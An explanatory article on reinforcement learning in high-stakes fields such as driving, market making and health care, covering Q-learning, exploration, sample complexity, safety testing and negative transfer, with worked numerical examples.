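# Reinforcement learning in driving, market making and health care: negative transfer, sample efficiency and safe exploration

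## How reinforcement learning works and why high stakes change the problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the numerical reward it receives after each action. Nobody tells the agent the right answer, but over many attempts it shifts toward the actions that bring more total reward. RL became well known for its use in games and robot control. Developers now also apply it to driving, market making (quoting prices at which a firm will buy and sell a security, and earning the difference) and recommending treatments to doctors, where a failed attempt can cause serious harm or financial loss.

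Practising on the real task is difficult in these fields. An agent has high sample efficiency if it reaches a given level of performance after few interactions with that task. A common way to raise sample efficiency is transfer, which means reusing data or learned behaviour from another task, such as a simulated one. Transfer is negative when it leaves the agent worse off than it would have been without the borrowed knowledge. Even with transfer, the agent usually has to try some actions whose results are uncertain. Safe exploration means trying them while staying within stated safety limits, during training as well as afterwards.

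### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), rewards and a discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates these parts with a vertical corridor of five squares. The agent starts in one of the three middle squares and moves up or down one square at a time. The episode, or one run of the task, ends when the agent enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

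In this example, the state is the square the agent occupies, and each move has a predictable result. Actions in real applications rarely do. A car that brakes on a wet road may not stop in time, and the transition probabilities represent that uncertainty. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A camera image or a patient's chart seldom contains everything that matters, so developers often include the last several observations in the state.

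The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. The best policy in the corridor is obvious (always move down), but an agent with only rewards to go on needs some way to credit a move that earns nothing now and leads toward one that pays. It does this by estimating totals. The total discounted reward from a given moment is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the next reward, $r_1$ the one after it, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more than it may appear to. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and ten decisions a second, a driving agent in effect plans about two seconds ahead, and a collision ten seconds away weighs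 about 0.6% of what an immediate one does.

The Q-value of an action is the expected total discounted reward of taking it in a given state and following a stated policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In this equation, $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value under the best policy. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The next state $s'$ occurs with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states. $\max_{a'}$ selects the best action $a'$ available in $s'$. The value of an action is therefore its expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of acting optimally from the next state onward.

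For the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation gives these values:

| Middle square | Moving up | Moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0.81 |
| Centre | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Lower | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Moving down from the lower square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving down from the centre gives no reward but leads to a square whose best action is worth 1, so the move is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving up from the upper square ends the episode with no reward. An agent that picks the larger number in each row takes the shortest route to the reward. At $\gamma = 0$, the values guide the agent only in the square beside the goal. At $\gamma = 1$, they no longer guide it in the centre, where both moves are worth 1 because an agent that moves up can always come back.

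Anyone who knows $R$ and $p$ can solve the equation by computer without the agent ever moving. In RL nobody knows them in advance, and the agent has to estimate Q-values from its own steps. One widely used method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the one implied by the latest step, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that gap to close. Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\eta$ is 1, and the agent walks down from the upper square. The first walk changes only the value of the last move. The centre's value rises to 0.9 on the second walk, and the upper square's rises to 0.81 on the third. The agent needs three walks to update three squares, even though nothing in this world is random.

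### Why the agent has to explore

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can settle on a worse one. Suppose it must choose between treatment A, which works for 60% of patients, and treatment B, which works for 50%, without knowing those rates. It tries each once, then always picks the one with the better record. There is a one in five chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A fails its only trial and B succeeds. A's observed success rate is then zero and B's will always be above zero, so every later patient gets the worse treatment. Kaelbling (1996), in *Greedy Strategies*, describes the general problem, in which early bad luck keeps the agent from gathering enough data on the best action to discover that it is best.

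An agent can solve this problem by exploring, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn about them. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy, the agent acts at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. The agent keeps trying every action, but the method ignores how far apart the estimates are. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent takes the lower-rated one 5% of the time, whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. *Reinforcement Learning* also describes Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of choosing an action depends on the estimates. At a typical setting, the agent takes the lower-rated action 45% of the time when the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, and almost never when they are 1 and 9.

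In the corridor example, an epsilon-greedy agent with perfect Q-values still steps into the dead end on one in twenty visits to the upper square, and misses a reward of 1. If the dead end stood for a collision, the harm would be far greater, but the agent would step into it just as often. Boltzmann exploration does better once the agent has a fair estimate of the danger, but for an action it has never taken, the estimate is only a starting guess. Kaelbling recommends another remedy, optimism in the face of uncertainty, as a useful heuristic. The designer gives untried actions high starting estimates, so that the agent drops one only after strong evidence against it. This can make the risk of overlooking a good action as small as one likes, but it also draws the agent toward actions about which nobody has any data.

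### Where the experience comes from

In online RL, the agent learns by acting in the task itself, so each exploratory action has real consequences. Training in a simulator still involves trial and error, but a crash wastes only computing time. Offline RL, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learns a policy from previously collected data and gathers no more, so the agent does no trial and error. The data can be a hospital's treatment records or a fleet's driving logs.

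According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), offline learning is most appealing when exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible, but its safety depends on what the dataset covers. A policy learned from records becomes unreliable once it leads the agent to situations or actions that the records do not contain. Even plentiful records can mislead. Shao (2026), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline sales data, in which fares and sales both surge in the holiday season. A learner without data on the season may wrongly infer that higher prices sell more tickets.

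In transfer learning, an agent uses knowledge from one task, the source task, in another, the target task. The source may be a driving simulator and the target a city's streets, or one hospital may supply the records for another. The knowledge can be raw data, Q-values, a whole policy or a model of how the world responds. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two tasks can differ in any component of the MDP. For a car, that could mean different sensors (states), a different steering range (actions), a new penalty for harsh braking (rewards) or ice on the road (transition probabilities).

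Zhu and colleagues also sort transfer methods by how much training they require in the target. Zero-shot transfer deploys the agent in the target without training it there, and few-shot transfer allows it a handful of interactions. Other methods let the agent keep learning in the target and aim only for it to learn faster than it would from scratch. Zero-shot transfer avoids exploration in the target, but the agent then cannot find out there that what it learned from the source is wrong.

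### The argument for guarantees

These pieces combine into an argument that many researchers make in part and a few nearly in full:

1. Learning in the target task takes many trials.
2. In driving, market making and health care, some trials cause harm that nobody can undo.
3. Reusing knowledge from source tasks cuts the number of trials, but it can mislead the agent.
4. Good average performance, or correction afterwards, does not make up for such harm.
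5. So agents in these fields need guarantees on both transfer and exploration.

The first premise is the least disputed. Shao writes that trial-and-error methods often need vast amounts of data, which is tolerable in video games and simulated robotics but a serious obstacle in autonomous driving, lending and medical treatment.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines a catastrophe as any error that cannot be repaired. Its example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A serious medical error also fits the definition. Market making fits less well because a firm can earn back a loss on one trade, but losses that exhaust the firm's capital or spread to other people do count.

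Some of the support for the third premise comes from robotics. Transfer relies on similarities between source and target, and performance in the target can fall when a method acts on similarities that do not exist. Jaquier, Welle and colleagues (2023) warn in *Transfer Learning in Robotics*, a review and position paper, that negative transfer can make a robot behave in ways that cause damage and can make training take longer than learning the task directly. Longer training defeats the purpose of transfer because the agent then makes more real trials than it would have without transfer.

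Their concrete case involves quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors. Researchers took a learned model that converts desired motion into control commands and moved it from one quadrotor to another with markedly different physical properties. The second aircraft flew worse than it did under a baseline controller without such a model. The researchers measured a loss of performance, not an accident, and they transferred a control model rather than an RL policy. Jaquier and colleagues present both dangers as possibilities and call negative transfer under-investigated in robotics. They also suggest that low-level knowledge tied to the physics of one machine may be more prone to negative transfer than general knowledge about how to carry out a task.

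The fourth premise concerns how researchers measure performance. Learning theory usually judges an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it collected and the reward a reference policy would have collected. The standard aim is for average regret per step to shrink toward zero. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, it is about 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. That low average could come from thousands of small delays or from a few crashes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to the standard aim because it permits arbitrarily severe mistakes as long as the average falls. They instead score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. By that measure, an agent that is safe 99.99% of the time at every step has about a 37% chance of getting through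 10,000 steps.

Some measures of later correction are even more forgiving because they compare the agent with the best policy only from the states the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent that has already ruined everything counts as a success by these measures, because no action it takes can make any difference.

A treatment that does better on average can still do worse for particular patients. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a person as harmed when the higher-ranked action leads to a strictly worse outcome than the lower-ranked one would have. The harm rate is how often this happens, and the harm value is how much the person loses. Researchers have to estimate these quantities because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment.

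A guarantee in this literature is a proof that, under stated assumptions and with a stated probability, the agent will not do worse than some limit. The assumptions are unavoidable. In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Because the agent cannot tell them apart from experience, it needs information from another source before any method can promise a good result.

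Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a cautious fallback policy to keep exploration safe. They accept mediocre performance during learning but require safety in every episode. They use the constrained Markov decision process (MDP), a standard formulation of safe RL, and prove that with high probability their agent keeps its expected cost within a set budget in every episode. The proof assumes, among other things, that the fallback policy is already safe in the real task. Because that policy may come from a simulator or old data, the safety guarantee depends on transferred knowledge. If the real task differs from the simulator by more than the designers allowed for, the proof no longer applies.

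The dependence also runs the other way. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, a study of highway lane changes, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to stating the whole argument. They say that learning from scratch is costly and risky, that mismatched source knowledge can cause negative transfer, and that even good transfer generally leaves the agent with some exploring to do in the target. A developer who controls only negative transfer or only unsafe exploration still faces the other risk, so the argument's conclusion requires both guarantees.

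The main opposing view is that developers can make such systems safe enough without proving anything about the learner, by testing a policy thoroughly before release, setting hard limits on its actions (a speed cap, a maximum trading position, a dose range) and keeping a person in charge who can step in. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and a doctor who reviews each recommendation or a driver ready to take the wheel may protect people better than a theorem whose assumptions nobody can check in practice.

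## What it costs to learn by trial

The case for guarantees assumes that learning takes many trials, while the opposing view assumes that developers can test a policy thoroughly before release. Theory can estimate, at least roughly, how many trials learning and testing require, and for rare harms testing can require more.

### Sample complexity and regret

Sample complexity is the number of samples (observed steps or episodes) an agent needs to come within a stated error of the best possible result, with a stated probability. Researchers write $\varepsilon$ for the error and $\delta$ for the probability of failure. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent must have at least a 95% chance of producing a policy whose expected total reward is within 0.5 of the optimum. Such a guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Regret measures how much reward the agent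 loses while it learns, compared with acting optimally from the start.

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose one agent loses 1 unit of reward on each of its first 100 patients and then treats everyone perfectly. Another loses 0.01 on each of 10,000 patients. Both have a regret of 100. If an error means a loss above $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first agent has made 100 errors and the second none. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, criticise regret for hiding this difference. But an agent can satisfy a PAC guarantee while losing $\varepsilon/2$ on every patient forever, and many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

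No algorithm can do well by both standards on every problem, even with only two actions. Dann and colleagues prove that if average expected regret always shrinks toward zero, no finite PAC limit on the number of errors can hold once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. To keep expected regret low, the agent must keep trying the treatment that looks worse, at longer and longer intervals, in case its early results were misleading. If that treatment really is worse, each try is another error. Dann and colleagues propose a stricter standard, Uniform-PAC, which with high probability sets finite limits on the number of errors of every size at once, but still allows some severe errors. They also give an algorithm that meets this standard.

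Steier (2026) argues in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that high-stakes uses such as clinical trials need PAC guarantees. But a PAC guarantee on the final policy does not protect the patients treated before the agent learns it.

### How many samples the worst case takes

The best-understood setting makes learning easier by giving the agent a generative model. The agent can query any state and action as often as it likes and receive a random next state, without first having to reach the state it queries. The simplest method draws the same number of samples, $n$, for every state-action pair and estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. It then solves the Bellman equation as if those estimates were exact.

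With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that this method estimates every optimal Q-value to within $\varepsilon$ from a total number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

They also gave a lower bound of the same form, so no method could do substantially better on the hardest tasks. Such a result is called minimax because it concerns the best guarantee any method can achieve on the worst task.

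Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the lower bound's proof as published in 2013 and give a new proof for methods that decide in advance how many samples to draw from each pair. They also show that the simple method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from the same order of samples, so the number of samples such methods need is known up to a constant factor. The lower bound they list for agents that choose each query based on earlier answers has the same factors, except that $\log(1/\delta)$ replaces $\log(SA/\delta)$.

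The factor $SA$ appears because, in the worst case, nothing the agent learns about one pair carries over to another. The $\varepsilon^2$ appears because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The logarithm appears because all the estimates must be right at once. It grows slowly. At $\delta = 0.05$, going from 5,000 pairs to 5 million raises it from 11.5 to 18.4.

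The cube takes more explaining. Here $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Total discounted reward cannot exceed $H$, so with $n$ samples per pair, sampling error can shift the estimated value of the next state by about $H/\sqrt{n}$. If an error of that size recurs over $H$ steps, the total is $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, and reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes $n = H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

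Azar and colleagues showed that this is too pessimistic, because the next state's value cannot be that uncertain at every step. The variance of the total reward is at most $H^2$ and is the sum of the contributions from all $H$ steps, so each step contributes a variance of about $H$, or a standard deviation of $\sqrt{H}$. The errors then add up to about $H \times \sqrt{H}/\sqrt{n}$, so $n = H^3/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

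### From samples to harms

For a small task with 1,000 states and 5 actions, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula without its constant and logarithm gives 5,000 × 1,000 × 4, or 20 million samples. Suppose every sample is an exploratory step in the real world and one such step in 100,000 causes harm.

| Discount factor | Allowed error | Samples | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 million | 200 |
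| 0.99 | 0.5 | 20 billion | 200,000 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 200 million | 2,000 |

The thousandfold jump between the first two rows overstates how many more samples are needed to look further ahead. The largest possible total reward rises from 10 to 100, so an error of 0.5 falls from 5% of that maximum to 0.5%. The last row keeps the error at 5%, and the number of samples is only ten times that in the first row.

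These figures illustrate how the harm grows, but they do not forecast how many people an actual system would hurt, partly because the constant factors matter a great deal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorems of Zurek and Chen place the worst-case requirement between about 2.7 million and 390 trillion samples, a range covered entirely by the phrase "up to a constant factor".

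Real tasks also have structure that the worst case lacks. A driving agent that has learned to brake for a red car should not need to learn it again for a blue one. In practice, developers use function approximation, usually a neural network, to estimate Q-values from features of a state instead of storing each value separately. According to Steier, an agent that must reach each state by acting needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $H$ is now the length of an episode. Theory can account for some of the structure in real tasks. If rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. With episodes of ten steps, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and ten features, that is 40 million episodes, regardless of the number of states. The first formula gives 20 million for 1,000 states and 20 billion for a million, so using the features reduces the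 number of episodes only in the larger task. The linear result depends on its assumption being true, and Steier warns that applying it to the features of an arbitrary deep network can produce misleading confidence.

The harm rate in the table is invented, and a constant rate is unrealistic. The real rate would depend on which actions the agent tries and whether a person can step in, and it should fall as the agent improves. Most important, samples from a simulator harm no one. But the count also goes up because no car or hospital has a generative model of the real world to query, and because strict safety constraints can require extra samples.

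### Samples for proof

Even if a developer could obtain a perfect driving policy without any training samples, showing that it was safe would still take a separate set of samples.

If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

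$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step uses the approximations $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 patient in 500 would.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to autonomous cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than those drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At ten decisions a second, the cars would make some 400 billion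 decisions in that time, far more than the 20 million samples in the first row of the table.

Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if the cars had a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If a car were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

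Safety can be shown in far fewer miles for common harms. Showing that autonomous cars match the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million failure-free miles, and showing the same for reported crashes would take 1.6 million. Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020. The opposing view is therefore better supported for minor collisions than for deaths, and prior evidence can strengthen it further.

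Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much such evidence is worth. Their method takes an assessor's confidence from other sources, such as the verification of a simple backup system that stops the car, and draws the most cautious conclusion compatible with that confidence. An assessor who is 90% confident in advance that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million, well above the RAND figure.

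### Why every change to the policy reopens the question

Test miles are evidence about the policy that drove them. An agent that keeps learning soon has a different policy, which has driven no test miles. The new policy may behave like the old one almost everywhere but differ in the one rare situation that leads to a death. If the old miles don't count, the RAND method would require 275 million new miles for each version, and the 100-car fleet would finish testing a version more than a decade after its release.

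How much partial credit helps depends on the assessor's confidence in the change. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has completed the 69 million miles and then receives new software or moves to a new city. If the assessor is certain that the change did not make the car less safe, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs another 170 million. This last figure is more than the original version needed, because the assessor began with a strong belief about the first version's safety but believes only that the second is probably no worse.

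Old evidence can lose much of its value even if the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving adds less and less. They leave changes to the software for future work.

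This counts in favour of proofs about learning. A test covers one frozen policy, whereas a theorem about the learning procedure can cover every policy the procedure produces, as the safety result of Wendl and colleagues does. But if the theorem assumes that some event is rare, the rule of three applies to that event's rate too.

A developer can also freeze the policy, test it, and release updates only occasionally. This makes testing more manageable, but the policy no longer learns continuously in use.

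### How far recent methods have cut the number of trials

Sample efficiency has improved a good deal in practice. One common benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) trained five large networks together and averaged their Q-value estimates to reduce noise. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the average human score, the middle half of the results averaged 0.96, against 0.84 for a single network of the same kind. Training took about eight times as much computing. Making one network five times wider lowered the score to 0.72 and took even more computing.

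Using more computing time to reduce the number of trials is attractive when trials are dangerous. However, the Atari benchmark is a poor guide to that danger, because it leaves out games that require advanced exploration and losing a game causes no harm.

Robots provide a closer comparison because their trials are physical. *WorldSample* (2026) uses a learned model of the world to generate additional experience from each real attempt. It reports average success of 82% over five tasks, compared with 56% for an existing method that also lets a person intervene. On two of the tasks, it reached 95% success with 50% and 33% fewer real steps. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a robot rewarded for progress as well as for finishing reached a set standard in 15 minutes instead of about 45. That comparison rests on a single training run for each method.

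Results like these can depend heavily on how much the task varies, and conditions on a street or in a hospital ward vary widely. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested two sample-efficient RL methods on a simulated manipulation task. The methods succeeded 84% and 94% of the time when objects started within a narrow range of positions, but 0% and 2% of the time when the range was broad, even though the second method had human help during training.

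Ankile and colleagues got better results by choosing where each attempt began. In one example, 95% of a policy's failures came from 25% of the starting positions. Their human operator therefore placed objects where the robot had just failed or had not yet tried, and took over when it went wrong. Together with a learned value function that picked among possible actions, this raised final success on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard imitation method. The gain came partly from returning to failures on purpose, which is easy with a robot arm and an operator standing by. In traffic, it would mean staging near-collisions, which developers can do on a closed track or in a simulator but hardly among other road users.

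### Why scarce samples lead to transfer

Even with these gains, a developer who learns only from the target task has to collect every sample where failure does the most harm. Simulated experience is far easier to obtain. *Squint* (2026) trained robot policies in simulation for 15 minutes and reached an average success rate of 96.1% there. On a real robot, the policies succeeded in 91.3% of 80 trials across 8 tasks, failing about seven times. That is impressive for so little training, but far below the reliability a car needs. Even a perfect record over 80 trials would rule out only failure rates above about 4%.

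*Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 review by Hassani, Hallaji and colleagues, finds that most recent transfer work relies on simulators or human input to reduce the data an agent needs. Market makers and hospitals can also use their archives of past prices and patient records, although old data can become outdated.

The lower bound on sample complexity holds for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities. Transfer from a source task can provide some of that knowledge, so the agent needs fewer samples. Suppose a simulator is exactly right about 95% of the 5,000 state-action pairs in the earlier example, and the developer knows which ones. The agent then has to sample only the other 250 pairs, at 4,000 samples each. The total falls from 20 million samples to 1 million, and the expected number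 of harms falls from 200 to 10.

In practice, the developer doesn't start with a list of the 250 pairs. Finding them takes samples from the target task, which the developer was trying to use less of. If the developer trusts the simulator on a pair it models incorrectly, the agent will plan with false transition probabilities and may choose a dangerous action because it looks safe in the simulator.

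## How knowledge from one task can damage learning in another

An agent misled by a simulator may still correct itself once it acts in the real task. The transfer was negative only if the agent does worse than it would have without it. To find out, researchers train a second agent from scratch in the target task, with the same algorithm and number of steps, and compare the two. Without that baseline, they cannot tell whether the transfer hurt learning or the task is simply hard to learn.

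### Why the verdict depends on the measure

In *Transfer Learning*, Torrey and Shavlik (2009) list three ways to compare the agents: how well each performs before any training on the target task, how long it takes to learn that task, and its final performance. Transfer can improve one of these measures while worsening another.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, saw knowledge from one task damage learning in another when they used RL to look for faults in simulated driving software. Their agent controlled a pedestrian and learned to walk in ways that made a car with a blind spot hit it. Each change to the blind spot created a new task. One version of the agent kept its network from the previous task and retrained only the last layer, a form of fine-tuning. Across four sets of tasks, two of them in a simple grid world, the fine-tuned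 agents started well ahead of agents trained from scratch but finished behind them in three of the four sets. When the fine-tuned agents did reach the same level, they generally needed fewer steps.

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, combine start, speed and finish into one number, called forward transfer:

$$FT = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

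$A$ is the agent's average success rate over the whole of its training in the target task, and $A_0$ is the same average for an agent trained from scratch. If $A_0$ is 0.5, an average of 0.6 with transfer gives a score of 0.2, and an average of 0.25 gives −0.5. Because the score uses averages over all of training, an agent can score zero if transfer helps it early on but hurts it later.

These measures suit simulators. In a clinic, each failure during learning means that a patient's treatment did not work, so the number of failures matters as much as the final policy.

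### A worked example with two clinics

Suppose a high dose of a drug succeeds for 80% of patients at a source clinic and a low dose for 60%. At the target clinic, the low dose still succeeds for 60%, but the high dose succeeds for only 30%. An agent there always gives the dose with the higher estimated success rate. It starts with the source clinic's estimates and treats the high-dose estimate as if it came from 50 patients, 40 of whom got better. For simplicity, its low-dose estimate stays at 60%.

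After $n$ patients at the target clinic have taken the high dose, the agent's estimate for that dose is on average

$$\frac{40 + 0.3n}{50 + n}$$

This falls below 0.6 once $n$ passes 33.3, so about 34 patients get the high dose before the agent switches. Each patient's chance of success is 30 percentage points lower than on the low dose, so there are about 10 extra failures.

A fresh learner, with no data from the source clinic, tries each dose on 10 patients. If it chooses correctly afterwards, giving the high dose to 10 patients causes 3 extra failures. If the two clinics had matched, the low dose would have been worse, and giving it to 10 patients would have caused 2 extra failures.

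| Extra failures | Clinics differ | Clinics match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with transfer | about 10 | 0 |
| Fresh learner | 3 | 2 |

When the clinics differ, the agent with transfer has a 30% chance of success with its first patient, compared with 45% for a fresh learner that picks its first dose at random. Both agents end up giving the low dose, so a study that compared only their final policies would miss this negative transfer.

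Transfer is worth the risk only if the clinics are likely enough to match. If $p$ is the probability of a match, the two agents have the same expected number of extra failures when

$$10(1-p) = 3(1-p) + 2p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{7}{9} \approx 78\%$$

If the source clinic has a 70% chance of being right, the developer would still do better to ignore it. This result assumes that the fresh learner chooses correctly, which favours the fresh learner. In matching clinics, after 10 patients have tried each dose, the better dose would have the worse record about one time in ten. Allowing for such mistakes would lower the break-even point.

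The 10 extra failures come from the weight the agent gives to the source data. Forty successes in 50 patients is 10 more than a 60% success rate would produce, and the agent gives up the high dose only when failures at the target clinic have used up that surplus. The total is the same however bad the high dose is. If the high dose succeeded for 50% of patients at the target clinic, the agent would need about 100 patients to give it up, at 0.1 extra failures each. The fresh learner would have only 1 extra failure, so transfer compares worse when the mismatch is milder. If the agent instead counted the source estimate as 10 patients, the surplus would be 2, and transfer would beat the fresh learner even when the clinics differ. Torrey and Shavlik describe a general trade-off in which methods that rely heavily on the source gain the most from a good match but often have no protection against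 a bad one.

### Different rewards

The five-square corridor from the introduction shows how a change in reward can mislead an agent. Suppose the target task has the reward at the top instead of the bottom, and the agent starts with the Q-values it learned in the source task at a discount factor of 0.9. In the upper square, those values are 0 for moving up and 0.81 for moving down, so the agent moves down, away from the reward.

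If the agent never explores and its learning rate is 1, it makes one unrewarded trip to the bottom and then moves among the three middle squares forever. Its positive value estimates shrink but never reach zero, so the move into the reward, whose copied value is exactly zero, never has the highest estimate. An agent without transfer that starts with all values at zero and breaks ties at random has an even chance of finding the reward on its first run. Epsilon-greedy exploration would eventually lead the agent with transfer to the reward, but at $\epsilon = 0.1$ it would make that move on only one in twenty visits to the upper square.

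The reward changed for two of the six possible moves, but four of the six Q-values are now wrong, because each Q-value includes rewards from later steps. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) adjusts the source data so that the only remaining mismatch is the difference in immediate reward. The saving in samples depends on the assumption that this difference is simpler to learn than the whole target task.

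### Different dynamics

Transition probabilities can change while the goal stays the same. The clearest example is in *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2018), where an agent had to balance a simulated pendulum upright by applying force to the left or right. The source and target pendulums were identical except that the sign of the control was flipped, so a command that pushed the source pendulum left pushed the target pendulum right.

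An existing transfer method, which started from the source solution when learning the target task, never balanced the pendulum. It settled at a much lower average reward than an agent trained from scratch and used far more samples. The flipped sign made no difference to the agent trained from scratch, which had to learn the effect of each action anyway. Joshi and Chowdhary's method also worked despite the flipped sign, because it first learned a model of the target pendulum that included the sign.

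The method that failed on the pendulum helped when the same researchers moved an agent from a calm grid world to one with wind in some places. The agent reached the top reward in about 120,000 steps, compared with 170,000 from scratch. Most of what it had learned still applied in the wind, whereas the source policy pushed the pendulum the wrong way every time once the sign was flipped.

Current systems make the same mistake. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, studied agents that play games without instructions and keep what they learn in notes and scripts, while the underlying language model stays fixed. In one game, the horizontal control reverses between levels. All three runs that used Anthropic's Opus 5 model carried the old direction into level 5, where it was wrong. Two of them then rewrote their scripts so that the direction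 had to be supplied again, and at level 6 they worked it out within a few actions. The third only corrected the stored value, which was wrong again at level 6 because the control had reversed once more. That run still cleared every level of all 25 games, so the error wasted actions but did not affect the final result.

Surface similarity can make such errors more likely. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that agents solved without borrowed memories but failed with them. In some cases, the agent had retrieved a memory from a problem that looked similar but had a different structure, and it adopted the wrong assumptions.

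### Source data that miss states the target visits

Even if both tasks have the same rewards and dynamics, the source data may not cover the situations that the agent meets in the target task. A neural network still gives Q-values for states missing from the data, but those values are extrapolations. The Bellman equation makes the errors worse because it takes the maximum over next actions, which favours actions whose values are overestimated.

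Suppose a driving agent has learned from logs that contain no ice. It may reach its first icy road at full speed, because speed was safe everywhere in its data. An agent trained from scratch has no experience of ice either, but it may still be driving slowly when it first encounters ice.

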